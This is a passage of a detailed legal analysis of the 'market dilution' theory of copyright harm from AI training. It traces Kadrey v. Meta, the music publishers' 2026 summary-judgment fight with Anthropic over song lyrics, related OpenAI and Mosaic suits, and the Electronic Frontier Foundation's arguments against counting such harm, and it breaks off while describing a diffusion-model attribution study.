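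Judge Chhabria's treatment of the first factor is also in some tension with his treatment of the fourth. Under the first, he credited Meta with making a tool that could "exponentially multiply creative expression", and he later counted the new expression as a public benefit that slightly favoured Meta. But when he turned to market effects, he treated the multiplication of new works as the harm, and gave it as his reason for rejecting Judge Alsup's comparison between training a model and teaching schoolchildren to write. Copying can benefit readers and hurt authors at the same time, and judges weigh such effects against each other in every fair use case. But he didn't explain how to tell when the damage to old works outweighs the benefit of new ones.

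### Which works he thought most exposed

Judge Chhabria didn't expect dilution to hurt all authors equally. He doubted that machine-written biographies would much affect Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate*, a celebrated book about Lyndon Johnson, but was sure they would affect lesser-known biographies of the same president. He thought Agatha Christie's sales were probably safe too, but he worried that "the next Agatha Christie" might go unnoticed among a flood of AI mysteries, or earn too little to carry on as a writer.

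Part of the difference is the author's reputation. People who want a particular author won't accept a substitute, and Judge Chhabria thought this especially true of memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them. Classics such as *The Catcher in the Rye* might also keep their readers. He was more worried about the typical romance or spy novel, whose readers may care less about who the author is.

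Chhabria also distinguished works by how much their appeal depends on creative choices. Someone choosing a news article wants a clear and accurate account of an event, while someone choosing a novel may care about tone, plot, characters and thematic depth, and may mind more whether a person wrote it. He therefore thought that news, gardening guides and images were among the works most at risk. He thought the market for magazine articles could also be badly harmed, especially if the AI versions were free. In footnotes he added that he was only predicting how markets would respond, not suggesting that famous authors deserve more copyright protection or journalists less.

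These predictions are sensible, but they create a difficulty for the theory. News and gardening advice are valuable largely for their facts and methods, which section 102(b) leaves free to everyone. A reader who gets the day's news from a model, in different words, is like the student in Judge Leval's example who learns the year of Roosevelt's illness from a snippet. Judge Chhabria noted that copyright protects the way a journalist expresses facts, but a reader who is just as happy with different wording probably wasn't paying for the journalist's. So in some of the markets where he expected the greatest losses, courts have the most reason not to count them. His argument is stronger for genre fiction, because people who buy a romance are paying for storytelling as well as information.

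The novelist with six mysteries about a harbour pilot would fall somewhere in the middle. Readers who have finished all six will probably look for the seventh by name, so dilution may barely affect them. She could lose readers who have never heard of her and just want a mystery set in a cold port, and those are the only kind of readers a first-time novelist has.

### Why Meta won anyway

By this reasoning, the thirteen plaintiffs in *Kadrey* were badly placed to show dilution, because most were famous fiction writers. They included the Pulitzer Prize winners Junot Díaz and Andrew Sean Greer, and the comedian Sarah Silverman, who sued over a memoir. But their case failed without a close examination of their sales, because they had hardly argued dilution.

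The authors' complaint alleged only that Llama could reproduce text from their books and that Meta had damaged the market for licensing books as training data. They didn't mention dilution there or in their motion for summary judgment. In its own motion, Meta pointed out that they had no evidence of lost book sales. Its expert had found that Llama 3's release had no discernible effect on sales of their books, or of other books in the training data, at least soon afterwards. In response, the authors made what Judge Chhabria called "fleeting reference" to a report by one of their experts, who had cited articles about AI-written books flooding Amazon.

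He said this raised more questions than it answered:

- Could Llama itself write such books, or would it be able to soon? Another company's model might have written the ones on Amazon.
- Did those books compete with anything the plaintiffs had written, such as Silverman's memoir or Rachel Louise Snyder's study of domestic violence?
- How many sales did the AI books take from the books they competed with, and would the losses grow as models improved?
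- How would the threat to the plaintiffs' sales differ if developers couldn't copy their books?

Meta had to prove fair use, and it had not conclusively shown that its copying would never harm the authors' sales. But the judge held that the fourth factor favours a defendant who offers evidence of no market harm if the copyright owner offers no empirical evidence in response, and the authors had offered only speculation.

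The plaintiffs asked Judge Chhabria to infer the harm instead, as the Second Circuit had done in a 2024 case against the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that let people download whole books. That court only had to infer that some people would take a free copy instead of paying for one. To infer dilution, Judge Chhabria would have had to assume that Llama could write competing books and that people would use it to do so. He would also have had to assume that buyers would choose those books over human-written ones, and over the plaintiffs' books in particular, and that training on copyrighted books had made Llama meaningfully better at writing them. He thought it "possible, even likely" that Llama would harm the book market, but he wouldn't find harm without evidence.

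Because Judge Chhabria considered the training highly transformative, the authors needed to "win decisively" on the fourth factor. He conceded that the outcome "may be in significant tension with reality" and blamed it on the arguments the authors' lawyers had chosen. The ruling bound only the thirteen authors, since he had not certified a class.

### What would have reached a jury, and how much is dicta

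The judge wrote that the fourth factor would have gone to a jury if the authors had offered "any evidence that a jury could use to find in their favor". Strong enough evidence might even have won them the case without a trial. A jury would decide only the disputed facts, such as whether AI books had taken sales from the authors, and the judge would then decide whether those facts made the copying fair. He didn't say exactly what evidence he wanted, but his questions suggest it would include sales data or market research that covered the authors' own kinds of book and connected any losses to the defendant's model.

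Copyright holders could still lose even with good evidence of dilution. Judge Chhabria suggested that training a model for nonprofit purposes such as medical research or national security might be fair use despite some dilution. Authors whose books face little competition from AI might also lose.

The law firm Goodwin's note *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025) treats the dilution discussion as dicta, and Meta would have won without most of it. Judge Chhabria did not have to reject Meta's legal objection to the theory, or predict that copying works for training without permission will be illegal in "most cases". *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows these lawsuits, singles out that prediction as dicta. The result did depend on his ruling, which favours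 developers, that speculation about dilution can't overcome a defendant's evidence of no market harm.

The law professor Matthew Sag, like the Justice Department, also criticizes the judge for writing about dilution "without the benefit of briefing". That is only partly fair. According to the opinion, Meta argued at the hearing that dilution doesn't count, and the law professors on its side made the same argument in their amicus brief. The authors suing Meta, who stood to gain from the theory, said almost nothing about it. The judge had therefore heard the objections, but nobody had argued in detail for the position he adopted.

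In its index of fair use rulings, the U.S. Copyright Office describes Judge Chhabria's conclusion in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* more cautiously than he did, calling indirect substitution "potentially cognizable". Whether or not his reasoning is dicta, it doesn't bind other courts because he is a trial judge, so they will adopt it only if they find it convincing.

### Support from authors and scholars

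The Authors Guild (2025), a writers' organisation that is also suing OpenAI, welcomed the opinion the next day. It praised the judge for recognising that courts must consider the overall harm to the creative professions, but criticised him for refusing to count lost licensing income as well. It argued that authors make their living by licensing their rights and that a market in licences for AI training already exists.

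The Guild also overstated what the authors had won. It wrote that Meta prevailed "only on technical grounds" and that the judge had in essence found unlicensed training not to be fair use. He had found that such training often won't be fair use in cases with better evidence. The lack of evidence is not a technicality, because the theory depends on AI books taking sales from human authors, or being likely to.

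Some scholars who supported the plaintiffs wanted competition to count earlier in the analysis. As the judge recounts, the *Amicus Brief of Copyright Law Professors* (2025) argued that Meta's copying had the same purpose as the books themselves, because training a model on a book is like a person reading it. He rejected the comparison and saw no sign that Meta had designed Llama to write books that compete with the plaintiffs'. But he added in a footnote that training a model built for that purpose could be less transformative. The Copyright Office had made a similar point about systems trained on sound recordings to generate new ones. Both therefore leave more room for a dilution claim against a music generator than against a general-purpose chatbot.

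Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the Copyright Office, takes a narrower view of the harm. In *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use*, she says that output that obviously imitates an artist's distinctive style may be evidence of market harm even if it infringes nothing. The output must be "recognizably derived from" a particular creator's works and able to compete with them, whereas Judge Chhabria requires no resemblance to any particular creator's work. The harbour pilot novelist could use Charlesworth's version against a model that produced recognisable imitations of her books, but not against one that produced hundreds of generic port mysteries. This narrower version makes it easier to connect the loss to the copying of particular books, but it also relies more on style, which copyright doesn't protect.

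Charlesworth goes much further than Judge Chhabria on the rest of fair use. She argues that training isn't transformative, because the works remain encoded in the model, which continues to exploit their expression. She also counts lost licensing fees as harm, and concludes that all four factors weigh against the developers. She writes that Congress should decide whether to grant them a broad exemption. A court that accepted all this could rule for authors without considering dilution. Judge Chhabria found that training was highly transformative and that lost licensing fees don't count. Under his approach, when a model reproduces almost nothing from an author's books, as in *Kadrey*, the author's case depends on dilution.

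Matthew Sag, who opposes the theory, now accepts a small part of it. Judge Chhabria took the term "indirect substitution" from an article in which Sag argued that such harm shouldn't count. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, filed in the OpenAI litigation in October 2026, Sag (2026) still rejects market dilution, calling it a speculative and collective harm that individual rights are poorly suited to address. But he now allows that "indirect expressive substitution" may count "in appropriate circumstances".

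## How rightsholders now argue dilution in court

The authors who sued Meta lost after barely arguing dilution and offering almost no evidence of it. Nine months later, music publishers asked another California judge to count dilution against Anthropic, and they submitted streaming data, company documents and sworn testimony.

Universal, Concord and ABKCO filed *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* in October 2023. They are suing over the lyrics of 499 songs, by artists including Beyoncé and the Rolling Stones. They allege that Anthropic trained its Claude models on those lyrics without permission and that Claude then supplied them to users. Judge Eumi Lee is hearing the case in San Jose, in the federal district where Judges Alsup and Chhabria issued their rulings.

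### The injunction Judge Lee refused

In March 2025 Judge Lee refused the publishers' request for an order to stop Anthropic from training on their lyrics while the case went on. To get such an order, a plaintiff has to show a likely harm that money can't repair. The publishers said they were losing control over their works, which damaged their reputations, and that Anthropic's copying without payment undercut a new market in licensing lyrics to AI companies.

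Judge Lee found too little evidence of either harm. The publishers' witnesses had said in general terms that unlicensed training was damaging, but she wrote that their statements "fail to identify any specific harm" (quoted in TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*). According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of the decision, *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the publishers had no evidence of lost deals or worse terms in their existing licensing markets. As for the new market, she objected that the publishers wanted her to "define the contours of a licensing market for AI training" before any court had settled whether training was fair use, Claims Journal (2025) reported.

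Her decision has little bearing on dilution. She didn't rule on fair use, and a loss that money can repair may still count under the fourth factor. Dilution also comes from a model's outputs, and Barry Sookman's *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments* (2025) notes that the publishers hadn't pursued a claim of irreparable harm from Claude's outputs. Anthropic had already agreed to maintain guardrails against reproducing lyrics, which the court approved in January 2025. The decision did show the publishers that general statements about damage to the music business would not satisfy this judge.

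### The publishers' motion

On 23 March 2026 the publishers asked Judge Lee to rule without a trial that Anthropic infringed their copyrights and that fair use is no defense. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), they allege all three harms that Judge Chhabria listed. They say Claude's copies of their lyrics replace licensed services such as LyricFind and Musixmatch, and that unpaid training threatens a licensing market in which they have already made deals with the AI music companies Udio and Klay Vision. They also devote about three pages to dilution, quoting Judge Chhabria's prediction that it "will often cause plaintiffs to decisively win the fourth factor".

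They argue that lyrics can do harm without copying anything. In one of their examples, an advertiser gets the words for a jingle from Claude instead of paying a songwriter. In another, Spotify's software picks a song with machine-written lyrics for a playlist over one with lyrics by a person.

The motion gives these examples under the first factor, not the fourth. The publishers argue that after *Warhol* a use is not transformative if it is likely to replace the original, and that Claude's lyrics serve exactly the same purpose as theirs. If Judge Lee agreed, competition from new lyrics would count against Anthropic under both factors, first by making the training less transformative and then as market harm. Judge Chhabria, by contrast, found Meta's training highly transformative and considered dilution only under the fourth factor.

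The publishers also make an argument about incentives that goes beyond his. Copyright encourages people to create, they say, but Claude doesn't respond to incentives, and a federal appeals court held in 2025 that the Copyright Act requires a human author. They argue that Anthropic is driving out the creators copyright is meant to encourage, in favour of material it doesn't protect. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who cites the Sega case for the value of new competing works, since people designed Accolade's games. But the publishers overlook the people who use Claude. Someone who sets Claude's words to her own tune is also a songwriter, and copyright gives her the same incentive to write the tune.

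### The evidence behind it

Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Concord, and ABKCO file new motion* (2026) reports that the motion came with a 47-page statement of 218 facts that the publishers call undisputed. Much of the statement concerns copying. The publishers say their investigators got Claude to reproduce the lyrics of all 499 songs word for word or nearly so, and their linguistics expert, Robert Leonard, compared the texts and confirmed the overlap. His evidence supports the claim of direct substitution but has no bearing on whether new lyrics reduce the income from existing ones.

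As evidence of dilution, the publishers cite an estimate from the streaming service Deezer that by January 2026 it was receiving more than 60,000 AI-generated tracks a day, and that such tracks made up 3 per cent of streams. They also say that AI songs have topped Billboard charts, as The News International's *Anthropic faces its next fair use test over song lyrics* (2026) reported. They quote interviews that Anthropic conducted, using Claude, with creative professionals who use the model. Some interviewees feared "streaming platform saturation", or that human work would be buried under automated music. The interviews are awkward for Anthropic, but they record fears and don't measure any loss.

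The publishers argue that they don't have to measure one. They rely on the rule about conduct becoming widespread and on Anthropic's burden of proving fair use. They repeated the point in August, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks these lawsuits. Their argument lowers the amount of proof they need, but they still have to show that new lyrics from Claude would reduce demand for the publishers' lyrics or income from them, and that this loss counts under the law.

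ChatGPT Is Eating the World lists two outside briefs supporting the publishers, dated a week after their motion. Eight music organisations signed one, including the Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record labels, and SoundExchange, which collects digital royalties. The other came from the Authors Guild and three publishers' associations, so book, news and scientific publishers are now backing a case about song lyrics. Four briefs supporting Anthropic followed in late April, from copyright professors, two groups of technology associations and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which told Judge Lee that dilution is not a legally recognized harm.

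### How a shared royalty pool spreads the loss

The publishers' most concrete dilution argument is that AI songs on services such as Spotify take a share of the royalty pool that would otherwise have gone to human songwriters. The Copyright Office had already raised the issue of shared royalty pools.

Suppose, for illustration, that a service pays out a fixed pool of $100 million for a year in which subscribers play 10 billion streams. A publisher's catalogue gets 500 million of them, or 5 per cent, and earns $5 million. The next year everything is the same except that subscribers also play 1 billion streams of AI songs. The catalogue still gets 500 million streams, but out of 11 billion, so it earns about $4.55 million, 9 per cent less than the year before.

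The loss depends on what people play. If AI companies and their customers upload a million songs that nobody listens to, the catalogue still earns $5 million. Unplayed uploads might make other songs harder to find, but that is a separate harm, and it would show up as fewer streams for the catalogue. Deezer's figure of 3 per cent of streams therefore matters far more to the royalty claim than its figure of 60,000 tracks a day.

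Other assumptions matter too. The table changes them one at a time, again with invented numbers.

| What changes | Royalty pool | All streams | Catalogue's streams | Catalogue earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI songs | $100 million | 10 billion | 500 million | $5 million |
| AI songs add 1 billion streams | $100 million | 11 billion | 500 million | $4.55 million |
| AI songs add 1 billion streams and bring in 10% more revenue | $110 million | 11 billion | 500 million | $5 million |
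| AI songs replace 1 billion streams, taken evenly from every catalogue | $100 million | 10 billion | 450 million | $4.5 million |
| AI songs replace 1 billion streams, all from other catalogues | $100 million | 10 billion | 500 million | $5 million |

The calculation also assumes the service pays for AI songs at the full rate. If it paid nothing for them and left them out of the count, the catalogue would lose money only when listeners stopped playing it.

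When AI streams add to existing ones, the catalogue's percentage loss equals the AI songs' share of all streams, which would be 3 per cent on Deezer's figure. But the publishers are suing one company, which makes a text model, and a song needs music as well as words. Suppose Claude wrote the lyrics for 2 per cent of the billion AI streams in the example, or 20 million. Those streams alone would cost the catalogue about $10,000, or 0.2 per cent of its income. The publishers can answer that a court must imagine every developer doing what Anthropic did. That would bring back the larger figure, except that it would have to leave out songs from developers that paid for their training data, even though a song made with a licensed generator such as Udio takes as much from the pool as any other.

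The publishers' claim also faces a legal difficulty. Judge Chhabria's indirect substitution involves a reader who picks a machine-written book over a human one. In the second row of the table, nobody has chosen an AI song over anything in the catalogue. The publisher earns less only because of how the service divides its money, and a popular new human singer would reduce its earnings just as much. The Supreme Court said in 1994 that market substitution is the only harm that matters, so the publishers' claim is easier to defend where AI songs replace plays of their own, as in the fourth row. To prove that kind of loss, they would need evidence about listeners' choices, which the pool formula can't provide.

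### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic filed its own motion on 20 April 2026, asking Judge Lee to decide the case in its favour. It argued that the publishers' dilution theory was wrong in law and that, even if the theory were right, they hadn't proved the harm.

Complete Music Update's *Universal Music has shot itself in the foot over AI fair use* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that fair use is "anchored on the problem of substitution, not competition". Anthropic argues that the question is whether it used the lyrics for much the same purpose as the originals, and that it doesn't matter if "a transformative use facilitated the entry of a new competitor". Judge Reinhardt wrote something similar about Accolade entering the market for games. Complete Music Update takes Anthropic to mean that no particular lyric from Claude substitutes for any particular lyric in its training data. The publishers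 would agree, but they think it is enough that machine-written lyrics as a class replace human ones as a class. Much of the disagreement is about whether "substitution" can mean that.

Anthropic supported its factual argument by quoting Universal, one of the plaintiffs. In March 2026, the month the publishers filed their motion, Universal told investors that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue" for its revenue. The statement hurts the publishers' case because executives have strong reasons to be accurate with investors and Universal knows its own royalties. Meta won the fourth factor with similar evidence, from an expert who found no effect on book sales.

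But the statement doesn't rule out harm. A real loss can be immaterial to a company of Universal's size, and the remark covered only what Universal was seeing at the time, while the fourth factor also concerns what would happen if the conduct spread. An average across the company's whole catalogue also wouldn't reveal much about new songwriters, whom the publishers expect AI music to "crowd out". They are in the same position as the next Agatha Christie in Judge Chhabria's example. They may deserve more sympathy than Universal, but the court in this case has to consider the market for 499 existing songs.

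Anthropic also played down its interest in lyrics. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) recounts the company's statement that it had trained Claude on billions of other works and had picked up the lyrics along with the rest of the web. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, swore that the company had "no interest" in the publishers' works specifically and that similar works were "fungible" for the model's purposes. By September, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026), Anthropic was calling the lyrics a by-product of collecting almost all the text publicly available online.

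The publishers used this in their August reply. They argued that if Anthropic didn't need their lyrics, it had no justification for copying them, and that Claude's usefulness for coding or drug research was irrelevant. The argument may help them under the first factor, but it weakens their case under the fourth. If any similar text would have served as well, Claude could probably write competing songs without being trained on these 499, and the publishers would face the same dilution. Their dilution claim is stronger if the court considers all copyrighted lyrics together, since a model trained without any songs would presumably write worse ones. But then they can't also ask Judge Lee to look only at Anthropic's use of their own works, as they do when they argue that the training wasn't transformative.

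Both sides had moved for summary judgment, so how much evidence of dilution the publishers need depends on the motion. They can win their own only by showing that no reasonable jury could find for Anthropic, but a genuine dispute over material facts is enough to defeat Anthropic's. Their evidence looks too weak to win outright on dilution, though it is much stronger than what the authors gave Judge Chhabria. Whether it is enough for a trial depends first on whether Judge Lee thinks the law recognizes this kind of harm.

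### The October hearings

Judge Lee heard arguments for a full day on 21 October 2026. Matt Oppenheim, for the publishers, argued that AI-generated material could crowd the market. He told her that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics over six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026), which drew on a Reuters report.

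Judge Lee asked how Claude's ability to write lyrics supported the claim that demand for the publishers' own works was under threat. The figure shows that people use Claude to write lyrics about 660 times a day, which is more than the *Kadrey* authors could show about Llama and books. It doesn't show how many of those lyrics became songs, whether anyone released or played the songs, or what the users would have done without Claude. Someone who wants a funny verse for a friend's birthday wouldn't have hired a songwriter or licensed a Beach Boys lyric, but an advertiser might have, and the figure doesn't separate these uses. Sonal Mehta, for Anthropic, replied that the publishers had identified no specific market harm from Claude or any other large language model.

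Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reported that Judge Lee seemed open to the fair use defence and said that even "mash-up" lyrics might qualify. In the motion, the publishers use "mash-up" for outputs that mix their lyrics with other text, which they call unlicensed remixes. They treat these separately from near-verbatim copies and from "new" lyrics, and only the new lyrics raise a pure dilution question. But the categories aren't always distinct, as Music Business Worldwide reports the publishers' claim that Claude sometimes reproduced existing lyrics when users had asked for something new.

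The categories came up again on 30 October. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue. The answer affects how much she has to decide. If she finds that Claude's copies of lyrics infringed and did enough harm to defeat fair use, she could rule for the publishers without reaching dilution. If she finds that those copies were rare, or that Anthropic isn't responsible for them, the publishers will depend much more on dilution. Anthropic argues that the person who types the request is the infringer, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the copies.

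As of early December 2026, no ruling on fair use had emerged in the case. On 4 November a California federal judge dismissed the claims in the publishers' separate, larger suit against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, which covers more than 20,000 songs. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* says the publishers may amend their complaint. That decision did not affect the dispute over the 499 songs.

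### The OpenAI and Mosaic cases

Two other groups of plaintiffs have cases at a similar stage. Judge Sidney Stein in New York is handling suits by news publishers and authors against OpenAI. In March 2026 he moved the deadline for the last summary judgment briefs from 16 October to 6 November, with no hearing date, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). Outside parties have argued over dilution there at length. Matthew Sag and the Justice Department reject the theory, while the Copyright Alliance's brief stresses the loss of licensing income. Even a judge who accepted the theory might find it stronger for novelists than for news publishers, because novelists' readers aren't paying mainly for facts.

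*In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, before Judge Charles Breyer in California, is a suit by book authors over language models from MosaicML, a start-up that the software company Databricks bought in 2023. *Summary judgment trial gets pushed back in Concord Music v Anthropic* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, February 2026) reported that the final briefs were due on 30 October. EFF has also filed a brief in the case. Any dilution claim by these authors would face the questions that the *Kadrey* plaintiffs couldn't answer, starting with whether anyone uses the defendant's models to write books that compete with the plaintiffs' own.

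## The Electronic Frontier Foundation's case against the theory

The Electronic Frontier Foundation is a nonprofit that works to protect free expression and access to knowledge. It argued against the market dilution theory in a May 2025 criticism of the Copyright Office's draft report, in briefs for *Concord v. Anthropic* (April 2026) and *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation* (August 2026), and in an August 2026 article. It filed the *Mosaic* brief, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), with Chamber of Progress, a tech-industry coalition. Many of the coalition's partners develop or use generative AI.

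### Which losses count

EFF's core argument is short:

1. The fourth factor counts only cognizable harm, which means harm to "a market that properly belongs to the copyright holder". EFF takes the phrase from a 1998 Second Circuit ruling.
2. A market belongs to the owner only if it trades in her protected expression, whether in copies of her work or in adaptations of it.
3. Copyright doesn't protect ideas, styles, genres or tropes.
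4. So if a new work shares only those things with hers, she never owned the market for it. Sales she loses to it don't count, "no matter how significant" they are.

The *Concord* brief applies this to songs. A publisher can count damage to the market for rap versions of its lyrics, because a rap version would contain the lyrics, but not sales lost to a new song that retells the original's love story or imitates its musical style. EFF adds that a court must be just as careful when someone takes only a little protected expression. It cites a 2002 Ninth Circuit ruling about a three-second video clip, which it reads as counting only the harm caused by using that clip.

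Under the EFF's argument, the novelist with six mysteries about a harbour pilot can claim copyright harm for readers who get her third book from the model, but not for readers who buy somebody else's story about a cold port. This holds whether she loses ten readers to such stories or ten thousand.

EFF thinks dilution has never counted as market harm, regardless of its scale, whereas Judge Chhabria thought it had always counted but had been too small to matter. EFF's position fits the Supreme Court's treatment of parody, where the size of a loss is irrelevant if copyright law doesn't recognize that kind of loss.

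The Copyright Office accepts the first step too, since it wrote that harm must arise from an interest that copyright protects. The disagreement begins at the second step. EFF argues that the competing book contains none of the novelist's expression, while supporters of the dilution theory point to the training copy, which contains all of it. EFF replies that what users make with a model is a separate use from training it. Without that reply, the four steps show only that the new books are lawful, which nobody disputes, and leave open whether a court may consider those books when it judges the copying done for training.

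In the *Mosaic* brief, EFF also accuses the plaintiffs of distorting the word "substitution". Courts use it to ask whether a particular later work is so similar to the original that people might choose one in place of the other. In *Warhol*, for example, the Supreme Court compared two portraits of Prince. The *Mosaic* plaintiffs instead treat all "fiction books" that might compete with their novels as substitutes. EFF is right that courts have normally compared one work with one other. Judge Chhabria agrees, but he attributes this to the technology of the time, while EFF treats it as a rule.

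EFF also cites a footnote in *Warhol* in which the Court said that whether a use causes economic harm is not part of the first factor. This is a fair answer to the music publishers, who want dilution to count under the first factor as well as the fourth, but it is incomplete because the same majority said that a use with the same purpose as the original is more likely to replace it.

### *Yonay v. Paramount*

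EFF bases its claim about what copyright does not protect on a recent Ninth Circuit case, *Yonay v. Paramount Pictures Corp*. Judge Eric Miller (2026), writing for the court, ruled that the film *Top Gun: Maverick* did not infringe the copyright in a magazine article about fighter pilots.

Ehud Yonay's 1983 article "Top Guns" described the US Navy's school for elite fighter pilots and followed two lieutenants through it. Paramount bought the rights and released *Top Gun* in 1986. After Yonay died, his widow and son cancelled the agreement, as the Copyright Act allows an author's heirs to do. Paramount then released the sequel in 2022 without paying or crediting them, and they sued.

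The heirs listed many similarities between the article and the film, including confident, competitive young men in gruelling training, a bar with a brass bell, and lyrical flying scenes that alternated with quiet ones on the ground. Judge Miller found that each was either a fact about a real Navy programme or an idea too general for anyone to own. Copyright protected the article's vivid phrases, but none of them appeared in the film. The heirs' expert also pointed to a shared theme, the hero who overcomes his limitations and triumphs. The judge rejected this too, noting that the theme is at least as old as Homer.

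The ruling helps EFF because it binds the trial judges in both *Concord* and *Mosaic*, and because it includes a reason for the rule. Judge Miller wrote that letting the heirs own such concepts would withdraw them from the "stock of materials" that other artists draw on.

But the Electronic Frontier Foundation also cites *Yonay* for a point the court didn't decide. The *Concord* brief states that, as a matter of law, a use is harmful under the Copyright Act only if it shares "substantial amounts of the original expression". Judge Miller used those words to explain why Paramount had not infringed. He didn't discuss fair use or market harm, and had no reason to, since a defendant that has taken no protected expression doesn't need a fair use defence. A company that has copied whole novels or lyrics does need one. Under *Yonay*, a new song with the same theme as an old one is therefore lawful,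 but the case doesn't settle whether Judge Lee should count the old song's lost royalties when she decides if Anthropic's copying was fair.

The opinion also makes the line between protected and unprotected material less clear than EFF's list of styles and tropes suggests. Judge Miller treated the article's "innovative structure" as protected expression and accepted that an original arrangement of unprotected elements can be protected. An AI-generated mystery that followed one of the harbour pilot's cases scene by scene might therefore infringe even if every scene were stock. The novelist could then sue over that book without needing the dilution theory.

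Yonay's heirs asked the Supreme Court in July 2026 to review Miller's decision.

### The veto

From these premises, EFF (2026) concluded in its August article that if courts accept the dilution theory, publishers would hold an "unchecked veto power" over "any expression" that could compete with something in their catalogues.

The argument depends on how copyright's limits work together. Besides fair use and the idea-expression distinction, courts apply the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Under another doctrine, *scènes à faire*, anyone can use stock elements, such as a detective gathering the suspects in a drawing room. All of these limits exist so that an author can't keep rivals out of a genre. EFF fears that the dilution theory would indirectly restore protection for the excluded material through the fourth fair use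 factor. A publisher still couldn't sue over a rival romance novel, but it could cite sales of such novels as a reason to forbid the copying used to build the AI tool that wrote them.

EFF argues that the theory's danger extends beyond AI, and cites the novelist Naomi Novik. She told Congress in 2014 that she had learned her craft by writing fan fiction, which puts other authors' characters and worlds into new stories. She later published her own fantasy novels. In EFF's words, she had "trained" on existing works and then "competed" with them, since a reader might buy her book about dragons instead of someone else's. If later competition counted against earlier copying, her fan fiction would have been harder to defend.

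Novik's example resembles the claim against AI companies because in both, someone copies protected material to learn from it and later sells original work to the same readers. Judge Chhabria would distinguish her by scale, since one novelist adds only a few books to the market. That distinction would probably protect Novik, but only because her output was small, whereas EFF's rule would protect her however much she wrote.

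EFF believes the veto would belong mainly to publishers, even though authors are plaintiffs in many of these suits. In earlier comments to the Copyright Office, it warned against trying to help creators by giving them new rights, because the publishers who control access to mass markets have much more bargaining power than creators do. This argument is about who would profit from the theory and has little bearing on whether it is correct.

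Taken literally, "any expression" goes too far. Judge Chhabria's version gives a publisher nothing to use against a rival who hasn't copied its books.

### Copyright's purpose and the people who use AI

The music publishers told Judge Lee that copyright exists to encourage human creation, which AI threatens to stifle. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) answers that this view is too narrow, because copyright rewards authors so that the public gets access to new work and knowledge, and doesn't favor work made in one particular way. EFF cites rulings that found fair use in image search engines, Google's book search and plagiarism detection software. The courts thought these tools served copyright's purposes, even though none of them was meant to produce new copyrightable works.

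Those cases show that a use can be fair without producing human-authored works, but they don't show that the effect on authors is unimportant, because a plagiarism detector doesn't substitute for a novel. EFF's *Mosaic* brief also quotes a 1975 opinion in which the Supreme Court said that private motivation must serve "the cause of promoting broad public availability" of the arts. The Court began the same sentence by saying that creative work "is to be encouraged and rewarded". Judge Chhabria would agree with the whole sentence, because he thinks the public will eventually get less if too few people can earn a living by writing.

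EFF also argues that most "AI-generated" works are better described as AI-assisted, because someone has to have an idea, put it into a prompt and keep revising until the result is right. The EFF article names several people who work this way. Nettrice Gaskins, a Boston artist, used AI to make a portrait of the science fiction writer Octavia Butler that the San Francisco airport displayed. Ana Miljački, a professor of architecture at MIT, made a documentary about Yugoslav war memorials. A company called Bronze works with musicians on songs that never sound the same twice. The *Concord* brief adds that people with motor impairments can create images by describing them aloud. The Copyright Office has registered more than 6,000 works that combine human and AI contributions. EFF concludes that judges shouldn't decide in advance which tools foster human creativity.

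The examples show that some people make serious art with AI, but not how typical those people are. Most of them work with pictures, film or sound, while Anthropic and Databricks are defending models that write text. Deezer's estimate of the AI tracks it receives in a day is about ten times the Copyright Office's total. The comparison is rough because registration is voluntary, but it suggests that a list of admirable projects reveals little about AI-made work as a whole.

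Human involvement doesn't remove the competition either. If millions of people become songwriters with Claude's help, established songwriters face more rivals than if Claude worked alone. But the examples do weaken the moral complaint. It is harder to object to new songwriters displacing established ones than to a machine doing so, and copyright has never protected anyone against newcomers.

The *Mosaic* brief also lists uses that don't compete with any author. Chemists have used a language model to plan and run experiments, a group of California newsrooms used one to make about 1.5 million pages of police records searchable, and blind people use one to get descriptions of what is in front of them. Judge Chhabria's allowance for models trained for medical research wouldn't cover these uses, because they relied on general-purpose models from OpenAI, which can also write romances. A ruling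 against training such a model because of the romances it writes would also affect the chemists and the blind users. This is one of EFF's better points, because supporters of dilution have to explain how the fourth factor can separate the uses of a single model or accept that a court must weigh all of them together.

### How often models repeat their training data

According to EFF, rightsholders turned to dilution because they have so little direct copying to complain about. In its August texts, EFF argues that large models are unlikely to produce infringing works, since the more data a developer uses, the less any one item affects a given output. The *Mosaic* brief cites MIT's announcement of a new study of diffusion models, the type behind many image generators, to support this claim.

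Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, asked how much a generated picture would change if one item had been missing from the training data. Training a new model for every missing item would have taken too much computation, so they built each model from parts trained on different subsets of the images. To remove an item's influence, they switched off every part that had been trained on it. They then generated the picture again from the same random starting point and compared the two versions.

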